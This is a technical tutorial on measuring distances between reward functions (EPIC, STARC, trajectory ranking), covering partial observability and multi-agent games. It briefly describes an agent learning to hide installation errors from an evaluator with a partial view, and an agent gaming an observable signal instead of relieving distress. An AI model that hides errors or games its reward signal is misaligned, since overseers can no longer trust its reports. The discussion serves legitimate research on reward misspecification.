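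Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to make these measures give misleading results. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the true goal. That state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it. The expert goes straight to the goal and is even less likely to pass near it.

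On random data, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. On expert data, its estimated distance from the true reward is 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. Yet agents trained on Mirage do about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Mixing expert and random moves reveals the problem because the expert moves often take the agent around the wall and the random moves then lead it away from the goal.

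A large disagreement between two rewards can barely affect the distance if it occurs on few transitions. Suppose a candidate equals the true reward except for a bonus of 10 standard deviations on a fraction p of transitions, unrelated to the true reward. If canonicalisation changes nothing, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 100p(1 − p)). If the bonus appears on one transition in 100, the correlation is 1/√1.99 ≈ 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. If it appears on one in 10,000, the correlation is about 0.995 and the distance is 0.05, although an agent trained on the candidate might still spend all its time collecting the bonus.

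Repeated sampling can expose this kind of problem. In the example, 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 transitions would miss the bonus and give a distance of 0, while samples that include it twice would give 0.07. Mirage's distance is similarly unstable on random data, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.035. The intervals for the learned rewards are all within 1 per cent of their means. An unusually wide interval is therefore a reason to look for a few influential transitions. On expert data the estimates stayed close to zero, so there was no such warning.

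Narrow intervals don't prove that the coverage is good. Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad distributions, including one that confined a random policy to a small square away from the goal. Under that distribution, the regression reward, one of the best, had a distance of 0.705, with an interval from 0.705 to 0.706, while the worst learned reward had a distance of 0.558. They report that EPIC's ranking changed under only one of the four distributions, but their figures also show the two AIRL rewards swapping places under a policy that heads for the wrong corner.

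The safest practice is to combine transitions from a random policy, a competent agent, and agents trained on each of the two rewards. EPIC's regret bound requires the transitions to cover what the optimal policies for both rewards do, and an agent trained on a deceptive reward is likely to go where that reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues point out that finding optimal policies is often intractable. But an evolutionary search has already trained agents on the rewards it finds, and their transitions are easy to record.

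The distance is worth computing separately for each source of data as well as for the mixture. If the results differ as much as Mirage's do, it helps to find the transitions responsible before interpreting any of the distances. A mixture still can't reveal a disagreement in states that none of its policies reach. If the rewards are programs, reading the code may show which states to add by hand, such as those that trigger a large bonus.

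### Controls with known answers

Before comparing the rewards of interest, run the same program on pairs whose correct distance is known.

**A shaped copy** of one of the rewards should have a distance of 0 from the original. You can make one by multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding shaping from a random potential. The shaping should be large enough to matter, and in their tests Nyanhongo and colleagues made it between one and five times the size of the reward.

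With EPIC's usual sampling method, this control mainly tests the code, because reusing the same batch cancels the shaping at any batch size. A positive distance suggests either a mistake, such as using different discount factors in the shaping and the canonicalisation, or gaps in the recorded data. With STARC in a large environment, the control also measures the error in the estimated values.

Comparing a learned reward function with a shaped copy of itself cannot show whether its values on impossible transitions are meaningless, because the copy contains the same values. A better test is to compare the network with a second one trained on the same data from a different random seed. The distance between the two is a rough noise floor, and differences between learned rewards that fall below it mean little.

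**A sign-flipped copy** should be at the maximum distance from the original reward, which is 1 for EPIC and 2 for STARC with L₂. Adding shaping to this copy too makes the test harder to pass by accident.

**A random reward** should be near the middle, which is 0.707 for EPIC and 1.414 for STARC with L₂. One random reward is not enough, because simple rewards can agree by chance. Suppose two rewards each put random weights, positive or negative, on the same ten unrelated features, all equally variable. Their correlation will average zero but typically be about ±1/√10 ≈ ±0.32, giving EPIC distances of about 0.58 or 0.81. A candidate at 0.6 would then be no closer than many random rewards. The control therefore needs at least a few dozen random rewards, built from the same features as the candidate, to show how many of them come closer.

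**Repeated sampling** provides the error bars. Each repeat should use new transitions and a retrained copy of any value network or transition model that the distance depends on. Gleave and colleagues estimated EPIC distances with 30 random seeds, then bootstrapped the results, drawing many new sets of 30 from them with replacement to see how much the average varied.

### A shaped copy that scored 0.897

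Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances in Reacher, the simulated robot-arm task, where the state has 11 continuous dimensions. The true reward penalises distance from the target and large actions. They trained a neural network to estimate the values of a random policy, used VAL for canonicalisation, and took L₂ for both the norm and the metric. Four comparisons with the true reward gave these results:

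| Reward | Correct distance | Estimate | Correct cosine | Estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.897 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Added second target | unknown | 1.257 | unknown | 0.21 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.378 | about 0 | 0.05 |
| Negated | 2 | 1.706 | −1 | −0.46 |

The cosine columns show 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance between two rewards of length 1. This is the cosine of the angle between them, and it plays the same role as correlation does in EPIC.

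Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because they sum absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That can explain the error for the shaped copy, but not for the negated reward, whose estimate is too small. A simpler explanation for both is that independent errors in the two canonicalised rewards move the cosine between them from 1 or −1 towards 0. The distance then moves from 0 or 2 towards 1.41.

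The reward with a second target was meant to be similar to the true one, since it only adds a penalty of 0.2 times the distance to another point. Much of its estimated distance of 1.257 from the true reward is probably noise, because a reward that differs from the true one only by shaping scored 0.897. Without that comparison, 1.257 would suggest that the two rewards have little in common.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that the noise is not a fundamental problem for ranking rewards, and the order matches their expectations. The ranking still needs some caution, because the reward with a second target is only 0.12 closer than the random one and the paper reports no error bars. Retraining the value network several times would show whether that gap is reliable.

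If a shaped copy scores this high, the first step is to try to improve the value estimates, using the control to check whether the changes help. If the score stays high, the remaining options are to report only a ranking or, if the rewards can be trusted everywhere, to switch to EPIC. Subtracting 0.897 from the other results would not correct them, because the error pushes some distances up and others down.

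### Convert the distance to a correlation

A Pearson distance D can be interpreted as a correlation using the formula from the EPIC section, ρ = 1 − 2D². A STARC distance on the scale from 0 to 2 has to be halved first.

| Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.27 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.707 | 0 |
| 0.87 | about −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 |

A distance of 0.5 means that the two canonicalised rewards have a correlation of 0.5, so each accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other. The rewards are therefore not midway between identical and opposite.

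On the mixture data in PointMaze, Mirage's distance is 0.397 (a correlation of 0.68) and the worst AIRL reward's is 0.894 (a correlation of −0.60), but agents trained on the two rewards did about equally badly. Neither distance is a percentage of lost return. Any report of a distance should also include the correlation, the coverage distribution and the results of the controls.

### Cross-check by training agents

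Training agents on thousands of candidate reward functions may take too much compute, but training them on a handful is often practical. Gleave and colleagues needed about 16 minutes per agent in the simple PointMass task.

We can train several agents from scratch on each of the two rewards, R₁ and R₂, and measure every agent's return under both. We should first check that training worked. Suppose agents trained on R₂ average 40 under R₂, while those trained on R₁ average 55 under R₂. The learning algorithm has then failed to optimise R₂, since better policies for it exist. A low return under R₁ for the agents trained on R₂ would therefore be little evidence about how similar the two rewards are.

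If training worked but regret is large despite a small distance, the first thing to check is the coverage distribution, by adding the trained agents' transitions to it and computing the distance again. If the distance is large but regret is small, the two rewards may share a good policy in this environment, and moving a wall or changing the starting states may make their good policies differ.

When there is no trusted reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be right because several methods reached a similar result. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but rewards learned from the same biased data could be similar because of that bias.

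### Cross-check by ranking runs

Another check is whether two rewards rank the same runs in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare a reward's rankings with a person's. The coefficient can also compare two rewards, and it needs no reward values for impossible transitions.

Take a set of pairs of runs, and use each reward's returns to decide which run in each pair is better. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two rewards agree and Q the number on which they disagree. Let X and Y be the numbers of pairs that only the first reward or only the second rates as tied. The coefficient is

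(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

Kendall's tau-b ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If two rewards agree on seven of ten pairs and disagree on two, and only the first reward rates the last pair as tied, the coefficient is (7 − 2)/√(10 × 9) ≈ 0.53.

As with episode return correlation, shaping can distort this comparison if the runs start in different states. For example, if one run starts in state x and returns 3, and another starts in state y and returns 2, the first is preferred. Shaping with Φ(x) = 5 and Φ(y) = 0 lowers the first return to −2 and leaves the second at 2, reversing the preference. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for runs that never end, shaping preserves all preferences if and only if the alternatives have the same distribution of starting states. To limit the distortion, recorded runs need to start in the same state and be long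 enough for the final potential to have little weight.

Rankings of single runs also don't show how much better one run is than another. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a safe drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes 10 per cent of the time has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. If a crash instead returned −100, the three runs would keep the same order, but the risky policy's expected return would be 9 − 10 = −1, so it would rank below staying parked. Comparing the average returns of policies therefore reveals disagreements that don't appear in the rankings of single runs.

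Limited but encouraging evidence suggests that the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between rewards in a small test environment. When the practitioners saw the coefficient as well as the reward functions, their success rate in choosing rewards that produced good policies rose by 41 per cent, and 82 per cent preferred having it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula with human preferences between pairs of single runs.

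The coefficient's reliability depends on the number of pairs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used 400 preferences to test how well the coefficient predicted preferences after agents had trained on rewards for a car-racing game, and found it reliable only above a certain number of preferences. The paper's main experiments collected only 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient probably helped little there.

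Ten pairs are too few because a reward can score well on them by chance. If there are no ties, a reward that ranks at random will agree with at least eight of ten independent preferences about 5 per cent of the time, which gives a coefficient of 0.6 or more. In a search over 20 such rewards, we should expect about one to score that well. When both rewards are programs, a computer can rank thousands of pairs quickly. The runs still need to be varied, because Mirage and the true reward would appear perfectly aligned on a thousand runs that never go near the mirage state.

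## When the agent sees only part of the state

The guarantees behind these distances assume that the agent can see the state. STARC's theorems, for example, cover policies that choose each action based on the full state. But an agent that shares a home with someone can't see that person's mood and has to rely on signals such as a sigh. Under this kind of partial observation, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, but not the state itself.

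The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a probability for each observation, given the last action and the state it led to. The agent can summarize its past actions and observations as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. As *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) notes, the belief is all the agent needs from its history to act optimally.

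*POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) gives the rule for updating a belief. The agent uses the dynamics to predict the next state, multiplies each state's probability by the chance of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be content or distressed, and sighs with probability 0.8 if distressed and 0.2 if content. After a sigh, the agent's belief that the partner is distressed is 0.5 × 0.8/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

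### A distance of zero keeps its meaning

Partial observation restricts which policies the agent can follow, but it doesn't change how much reward each policy yields. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) accordingly treats a POMDP as an ordinary decision process in which the agent can use only policies based on its observations.

These policies may use memory, but shaping still shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, because the shaping terms cancel however the agent chooses its actions. S'-redistribution doesn't change expected returns either. The agent acts before the environment draws the next state, so the expected reward for a given state and action is the same whatever the agent remembers. If the STARC distance between two rewards is exactly 0, they therefore rank all available policies the same way.

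The one exception is an agent that receives its own past rewards as input. In a constructed example, a partner is content or distressed with equal probability at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent can help or ignore the partner but can't observe the partner's mood. Helping gives a reward of 1 if the partner is distressed and −0.9 if the partner is content, and ignoring gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent's best policy is to always help, which has an expected discounted return of (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

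Adding shaping with a potential of 10 for distress and 0 for contentment lets the agent infer the partner's next mood from its reward. For example, ignoring a content partner gives a reward of 9 if the partner becomes distressed and 0 if not. Every other combination of mood and action also gives a different reward for each next mood. From the second step on, the agent can therefore choose to help only when the partner is distressed, which raises its return under the original reward to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.55. The shaping makes this new behaviour possible without changing how any fixed behaviours rank.

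### Two distances that mislead

Distances above zero are less reliable. Take the same partner and an agent that sees neither moods nor rewards, and compare four reward functions, all of which pay 0 for ignoring:

- R₁ pays 1 for helping a distressed partner and 0 for helping a content one.
- R₂ pays 0 for helping a distressed partner and 1 for helping a content one.
- R_A pays 1 for helping a distressed partner and −0.9 for helping a content one.
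- R_B pays 1 for helping a distressed partner and −1.1 for helping a content one.

VAL is easy to compute here because the next mood is random whatever the agent does, so the average future value is the same after every action and cancels out. If the fixed policy chooses to help half the time, the VAL form is the reward minus the average reward of the two actions in that mood.

| Mood and action | R₁ | R₂ | R_A | R_B |
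|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, help | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distressed, ignore | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Content, help | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Content, ignore | 0 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Each column averages zero, and all four rows are equally likely. In every row either R₁ or R₂ is zero, so the products sum to zero and the correlation is 0. The Pearson distance is therefore √(1/2) ≈ 0.707. Yet each time the agent helps, there is an even chance that the partner is distressed, so helping earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. Every available policy therefore has the same expected return under R₁ as under R₂.

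Partial observability breaks completeness, the guarantee that a large distance means some change of policy is acceptable under one reward and bad under the other. Such changes still exist, but the agent may be unable to make them. For example, an agent that can't see its partners' moods can't switch from helping only distressed partners to helping only content ones.

For R_A and R_B, the products sum to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2475 + 0.2475 = 0.995, and the squares sum to 0.905 and 1.105. The correlation is 0.995/√(0.905 × 1.105) ≈ 0.995, so the distance is only 0.05. But helping earns 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 per step on average under R_A, and 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 under R_B. So the best available policy is to always help under R_A and to never help under R_B, and the two rewards rank all available policies in opposite orders.

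If the range of returns covers only available policies, this breaks soundness, the guarantee that a small distance limits the loss to a small share of that range. The original theorem still holds because its range includes policies that respond to the mood. Under R_A, those policies earn between −0.45 and 0.5 per step, so a loss of 0.05 is about 5 per cent of the range. But the agent in the example can earn only between 0 and 0.05, so by following R_B it loses everything it could have gained. Changing the penalties to 0.99 and 1.01 shrinks the distance to 0.005, but the agent still loses everything it could have gained. So no constant can restore the guarantee for available policies.

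The polytope from the STARC section shows both problems. With two moods, the full set of policies is a square, with the frequency of helping distressed partners along one side and the frequency of helping content ones along the other. An agent that can't tell the moods apart can only follow policies on the diagonal. The arrows for R₁ and R₂ are at right angles but have equal components along the diagonal. The arrows for R_A and R_B are nearly parallel, but their components along the diagonal are small and point in opposite directions.

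A reversal this complete happens only when the agent has very weak evidence about the state. Under R_A, helping is better when the agent's belief in distress is above 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47, and under R_B, when it is above 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.52. If the agent hears the sighs described earlier, its belief is always 0.8 or 0.2, so the two rewards have the same best policy. Hearing sighs also separates R₁ from R₂, because helping only after a sigh earns 0.4 per step under R₁ and 0.1 under R₂.

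One way to judge the risk is to divide the range of returns over all policies by the range over those available to the agent. This ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19 for R_A, so the soundness guarantee is 19 times weaker for the agent than it appears. For R₁ the ratio is 1, so the guarantee is as strong as it appears.

### Averaging over beliefs

One remedy is to treat the agent's belief as the state, since the agent always knows its own belief. The reward for an action is then its average reward across states, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each.

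VAL is easy to extend to this setting if its fixed policy acts at random. Such a policy ignores observations, so its value at a belief is the average of its values in the hidden states, weighted by that belief. A program can therefore compute the VAL forms for hidden states as before, then average them with the agent's beliefs as weights.

In the example, the belief is always 0.5. For both R₁ and R₂, the averaged form is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 for helping and −0.25 for ignoring, so the distance between them is 0. For R_A, it is (0.5 − 0.45)/2 = 0.025 for helping and −0.025 for ignoring. For R_B, the signs are reversed, so the distance between R_A and R_B is 1. Both distances are now correct for this agent.

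But beliefs usually take infinitely many values. If the partner's moods lasted for several steps, each sigh or silence could move the belief to a value it had never had. The STARC theorems assume finitely many states, so they don't apply.

Cutting runs off after a fixed number of steps makes the problem finite again, with one state for each possible history. But with γ = 0.9, covering 99 per cent of the weight in the return takes 44 steps. With two actions and two observations, each step has four possibilities, which gives 4⁴⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ histories. In practice, a program would have to sample beliefs from recorded runs. No published theorem seems to connect the resulting distance to regret.

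Part of the theory extends to infinitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that trade off reward against randomness in their behaviour, over a fixed number of steps and with full observation. It proves that potential shaping is the only way to change the reward without changing these agents' optimal behaviour, apart from changes on events that have probability zero. Because an agent fully observes its own belief, this result should also hold when the states are beliefs. But it doesn't measure how far apart two rewards are when they aren't equivalent.

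### Potentials over beliefs and histories

Treating beliefs as states also introduces harmless reward changes that a distance over hidden states can't represent. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) extended shaping to potentials that depend on the agent's belief, adding γΦ(b') − Φ(b) when the belief changes from b to b'. The potential can be the average of an ordinary state potential over the belief, or it can measure how certain the agent is.

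An averaged potential is the same in expectation as shaping over hidden states, so it adds nothing new. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses an averaged potential for an agent that tracks its progress through a task with unreliable sensors. A certainty potential, however, can't be reproduced by any function of the partner's mood, because the agent can be certain or uncertain whichever mood the partner is in. A distance has to canonicalise over beliefs to treat a reward shaped by a certainty potential as equivalent to the original.

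Eck and colleagues tested belief potentials on a robot that inspects rocks of unknown quality on a grid. The robot earns 10 for collecting a good rock, loses 10 for a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving. A planner that looked only a few steps ahead tended to take the guaranteed 10 for leaving. With a potential that favoured being sure about the rocks before leaving, the planner earned much more of the original reward.

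The cancellation works for potentials that depend on almost anything. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a potential can depend on the full history of states, such as the number of subgoals reached so far, without changing the best policy. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, showed that the potential can depend on any variables, provided that the expected leftover from the first and last potentials doesn't depend on the agent's choice of action. A potential based on a belief therefore doesn't change the best policy, even if the belief is badly calibrated.

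The averaging shortcut for VAL fails when a reward depends nonlinearly on the belief, as certainty does. The program must then estimate the values of beliefs directly. Molloy proved that if such a reward changes smoothly with the belief, so does the best achievable value, for any discount factor below 1. Earlier results for endless runs required a discount factor below 0.5. Smoothness makes it possible to approximate values from a limited set of beliefs, but Molloy's theorem concerns the optimal policy, and VAL uses a fixed one.

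### Comparing only available policies

Another remedy, which doesn't use beliefs, is to collect a varied set of policies that the agent could actually follow, estimate each one's expected return under both rewards, and compute the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. Shaping has no effect on this distance if all policies face the same distribution of starting states. In the partner example, policies that help with different probabilities give a distance of 0 between R₁ and R₂ and 1 between R_A and R_B.

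This requires many runs because the returns are noisy. Under R_A, always helping has an expected return of 0.5, but the returns of single runs have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so it takes around 500 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

The set of policies may also leave out the ones that matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that the policies in a POMDP form a continuum. Searching for the best policies is not a general solution either. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) notes that solving infinite-horizon POMDPs is undecidable in the worst case. With discounting, a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by looking further ahead, but the number of histories to consider grows exponentially.

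Limiting the agent's memory makes the problem smaller. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) merges histories that no agent with a given amount of memory could tell apart over a fixed number of steps. If the reward depends only on observations and actions, and the agents can keep track of time, merging preserves every such agent's expected return exactly. Comparing rewards over the merged histories would then involve only finitely many states.

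For rewards that depend on hidden facts, Nixon proves only an upper bound on the error, which can be too loose to use. In a standard test problem called Tiger, the agent earns 10 for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the one with a tiger behind it. The bound is useless there because the penalty depends on where the tiger is, which the agent never observes directly. A reward for relieving someone's distress also depends on something the agent can't observe directly.

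### Hidden facts against observations

A theorist would naturally define a social drive by another person's actual distress, but a search can only build a reward from signals its program can read. Suppose the partner sighs or stays quiet before the agent acts, with the probabilities given earlier. The theorist's reward is 1 for helping a distressed partner, and the evolved reward is 1 for helping after a sigh.

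Including the signal in the state makes both rewards functions of the same four states. Averaging the evolved reward over signals to get a reward for each mood gives the wrong value for an agent that responds to sighs. A distressed partner sighs 80 per cent of the time, so the average reward for helping one is 0.8. But an agent that helps only after a sigh receives a reward of 1 every time it helps a distressed partner.

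| Mood and signal | Probability | Theorist's reward, VAL form for helping | Evolved reward, VAL form for helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, sigh | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distressed, quiet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Content, sigh | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Content, quiet | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The values for ignoring are the same with the sign reversed. The average product is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the average square is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for each reward. The correlation is 0.8, so the distance is 0.32 for an agent that can see moods as well as hear sighs.

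When an agent can only hear sighs, the rewards should be averaged over its beliefs about whether its partner is distressed. Under the theorist's reward, helping is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after a sigh and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 otherwise, while the evolved reward stays at 0.5 and 0. The correlation rises to 0.1/√(0.085 × 0.125) ≈ 0.97, and the distance falls to 0.12. Both figures assume that the agent can't influence the signal. If some action made a content partner sigh, the agent could use it to earn more of the evolved reward without relieving distress, so the transitions used for the comparison should include that action.

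### Which rewards the evidence can identify

Partial observation also limits what data can reveal about a reward. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that an agent's behaviour doesn't, in general, determine its reward and the hidden dynamics. For problems with a fixed end, behaviour does determine both if the analyst already knows enough, including the number of hidden states, the initial belief, and the rewards and final values for one reference action. Shaping makes a condition of this kind necessary even when the agent observes the full state.

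When the evaluator, rather than the agent, has a limited view, the ambiguity in the reward can be more dangerous than shaping. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies a person who compares runs after seeing only part of what happened, while the agent sees everything. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the person's beliefs, the person's choices determine the returns only up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under those beliefs. In some cases no such change is possible, so the returns are determined up to the constant. In others, rewards that fit the choices perfectly can have very different best policies.

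In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log either way, so the person's choices reveal only the average value of success with and without suppression. A reward that greatly overvalues success with suppression can fit the data as well as the true reward does, and an agent trained on it may learn to hide errors.

An evaluator who can't see the partner's mood would make the same choices under R₁ and R₂, because the difference between the rewards, 1 for helping a distressed partner and −1 for helping a content one, averages to zero. But if the true reward is R₁ and the program learns R₂, an agent that can see moods may help only content partners and earn nothing under R₁. The distance of 0.707 is therefore misleading for an agent that can't see moods but reflects a real risk for one that can.

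## Several agents learning together

In the previous section, the partner's mood changed at random. Real partners choose what to do, and they may be learning too, each from its own reward function.

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models several agents acting together. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a discount factor, dynamics and one reward function per player. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after a joint action, which consists of one action from each player. Player i's reward, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s'), can depend on every player's action. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state and a single round is a table of payoffs, called a matrix game.

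A player in such a game usually has no policy that is best whatever the others do. A best response is a policy that maximises the player's own expected return given the other players' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its policy alone. A game can have several equilibria with very different returns.

### A prisoner's dilemma with concern for the partner

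In a constructed example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player's reward is its own payoff plus w times its partner's payoff, so w measures concern for the partner.

| Outcome for one player | Reward | w = 0 | w = 0.66 | w = 0.67 |
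|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 3w | 3 | 4.98 | 5.01 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | 5w | 0 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 + w | 1 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w > 5, so w must exceed 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5w > 1 + w, so w must exceed 1/4. Suppose both players have the same w. If it is below 1/4, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If it is above 2/3, cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Between these values, each player's best response is the opposite of its partner's move, so one cooperates and the other defects.

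The middle range also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each cooperates with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w), which makes the other indifferent between its two actions.

### Shaping still preserves equilibria

Lu and colleagues proved that potential shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of every Markov game unchanged. Each player can have its own potential function, as long as it is zero in terminal states. When the policies of all players but one are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary decision process, where shaping shifts the expected return of all its policies by the same amount. Its best responses therefore stay the same. Since the same is true of every player, the equilibria don't change either.

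The theorem also establishes that potential shaping is necessary, because any other bonus that depends on the current and next states changes the equilibrium of some game. The proof uses three states. Player 1 can go straight from the first to the third or take a detour through the second, and the other players' actions have no effect. Suppose the bonuses on the detour are worth Δ more in total than the bonus on the direct route. Let the original reward be Δ/2 for the direct route and zero otherwise. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without the bonuses and worse by Δ/2 with them. Because only Player 1's actions matter, this is the single-agent converse from 1999 and has the same limitation.

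Shaping can change what agents try first as they learn, and so lead them to a different equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) considers replacing the reward altogether, in games with deterministic dynamics where each agent may see only part of the state. It concludes that the old and new games have the same Nash equilibria if, for each agent and any fixed policies of its partners, the new reward ranks all possible runs in the same order as the old one. With the partners' policies fixed, each deterministic policy produces a single run, so the policy that leads to the top-ranked run is best under both rewards.

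This argument works only if the partners don't randomise. In the example, w = 0.3 and w = 0.5 rank the four outcomes in the same order, and both give equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. But in the randomised equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 0.2/1.3 ≈ 0.15 when w = 0.3 and 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 when w = 0.5. The probabilities differ because, as in the earlier driving example, the ranking of single outcomes doesn't determine the ranking of gambles between them.

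Abboud and Gal's experiments show that agents can end up far from equilibrium in practice. They trained agents to find paths through a crowded grid, using a reward network that learned to approximately reproduce the original ranking. Agents that explored too little ended up stepping back and forth, which earned a small reward half the time.

### A distance for one set of partners

For one agent, the other agents' policies are part of the dynamics because they help determine the next state. DARD and STARC both use the dynamics, so the distances they compute hold only for a specified set of partner policies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct while their policies are fixed, but not while all the agents are learning.

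The choice of partners can decide the whole result. Let a partner cooperate with probability q whatever the player does. The player's average gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

q(3w − 2) + (1 − q)(4w − 1).

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q and the agent gives weight w to the partner's payoff. The agent's expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is −1 − q when w = 0, which is always negative. When w = 0.5 it is 1 − 1.5q, which is negative only if q is above 2/3. Both rewards therefore favour defection against a partner who cooperates 80 per cent of the time, and the STARC distance between them is 0. If the partner cooperates half the time, the rewards favour opposite actions and the distance is 1, the maximum on the Pearson scale used here. A researcher who used only partners who cooperate more than two-thirds of the time would conclude that selfishness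 and substantial concern for others were the same motive.

One remedy is to compute the distance over joint actions, as if a single controller chose for everybody. If the STARC distance is then 0, the two rewards rank all joint policies alike, so a player has the same best responses to any partners under both. In this one-round game, with all four outcomes equally likely, the calculation reduces to the Pearson distance between the columns of the table. The distance between the rewards for w = 0 and w = 0.5 is about 0.25, whoever the partner is.

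Even this distance doesn't limit how much a player can lose once its partners adapt. STARC's regret bound covers a change from one joint policy to another that scores at least as high under the second reward. This includes the case where a player improves its own policy while its partners keep theirs fixed. If the partners then respond, the new joint policy may be worse for the player under both rewards, in which case the bound no longer applies.

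### Nearly equal rewards, different equilibria

The rewards with w = 0.66 and w = 0.67 show how much this matters. If we treat the partner's move like the hidden mood in the previous section, with both moves equally likely, the VAL form is the reward minus its average over the player's two actions.

| Partner's move | VAL form for cooperating, w = 0.66 | VAL form for cooperating, w = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
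| Cooperate | (4.98 − 5)/2 = −0.01 | (5.01 − 5)/2 = 0.005 |
| Defect | (3.30 − 1.66)/2 = 0.82 | (3.35 − 1.67)/2 = 0.84 |

The values for defecting are the same with the sign reversed. Over all four outcomes, the products sum to 1.3775 and the squares to 1.345 and 1.41125. The correlation is about 0.9998, so the distance is only 0.009.

Yet with w = 0.67, both players cooperate, while with w = 0.66 there are equilibria in which only one does. If a player's partner always cooperates, the player loses at most 0.02 by following the wrong one of these rewards. But in the equilibria where only one player cooperates, that player gets 3.30 under w = 0.66 instead of the 4.98 it would get from mutual cooperation, a loss of half the range of possible rewards.

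How often this happens depends on training. Agents with separate networks can settle into unequal roles. With w = 0.66, there is also a randomised equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability 1.64/1.66 ≈ 0.988. If both agents run the same policy network, as Abboud and Gal's do, and nothing in their observations tells them apart, they can reach only this equilibrium. They would then behave almost the same as agents with w = 0.67.

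### Pleasure at a partner's cooperation

A distance based on equilibria can also miss a real difference in motive. Suppose a selfish player gets an extra 2 whenever its partner cooperates, whatever the player does. In a single round, this raises the rewards for cooperating and defecting equally, so the player's best responses stay the same. Subtracting the player's average reward over its own actions removes the bonus, so the distance from the original reward is 0.

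If the players meet repeatedly, the bonus can change what the player should do. Suppose γ is 0.4 and the partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round.

| Player's behaviour | Return without the bonus | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/0.6 = 5 | 5/0.6 ≈ 8.33 |
| Always defect | 5 + 0.4/0.6 ≈ 5.67 | 7 + 0.4/0.6 ≈ 7.67 |

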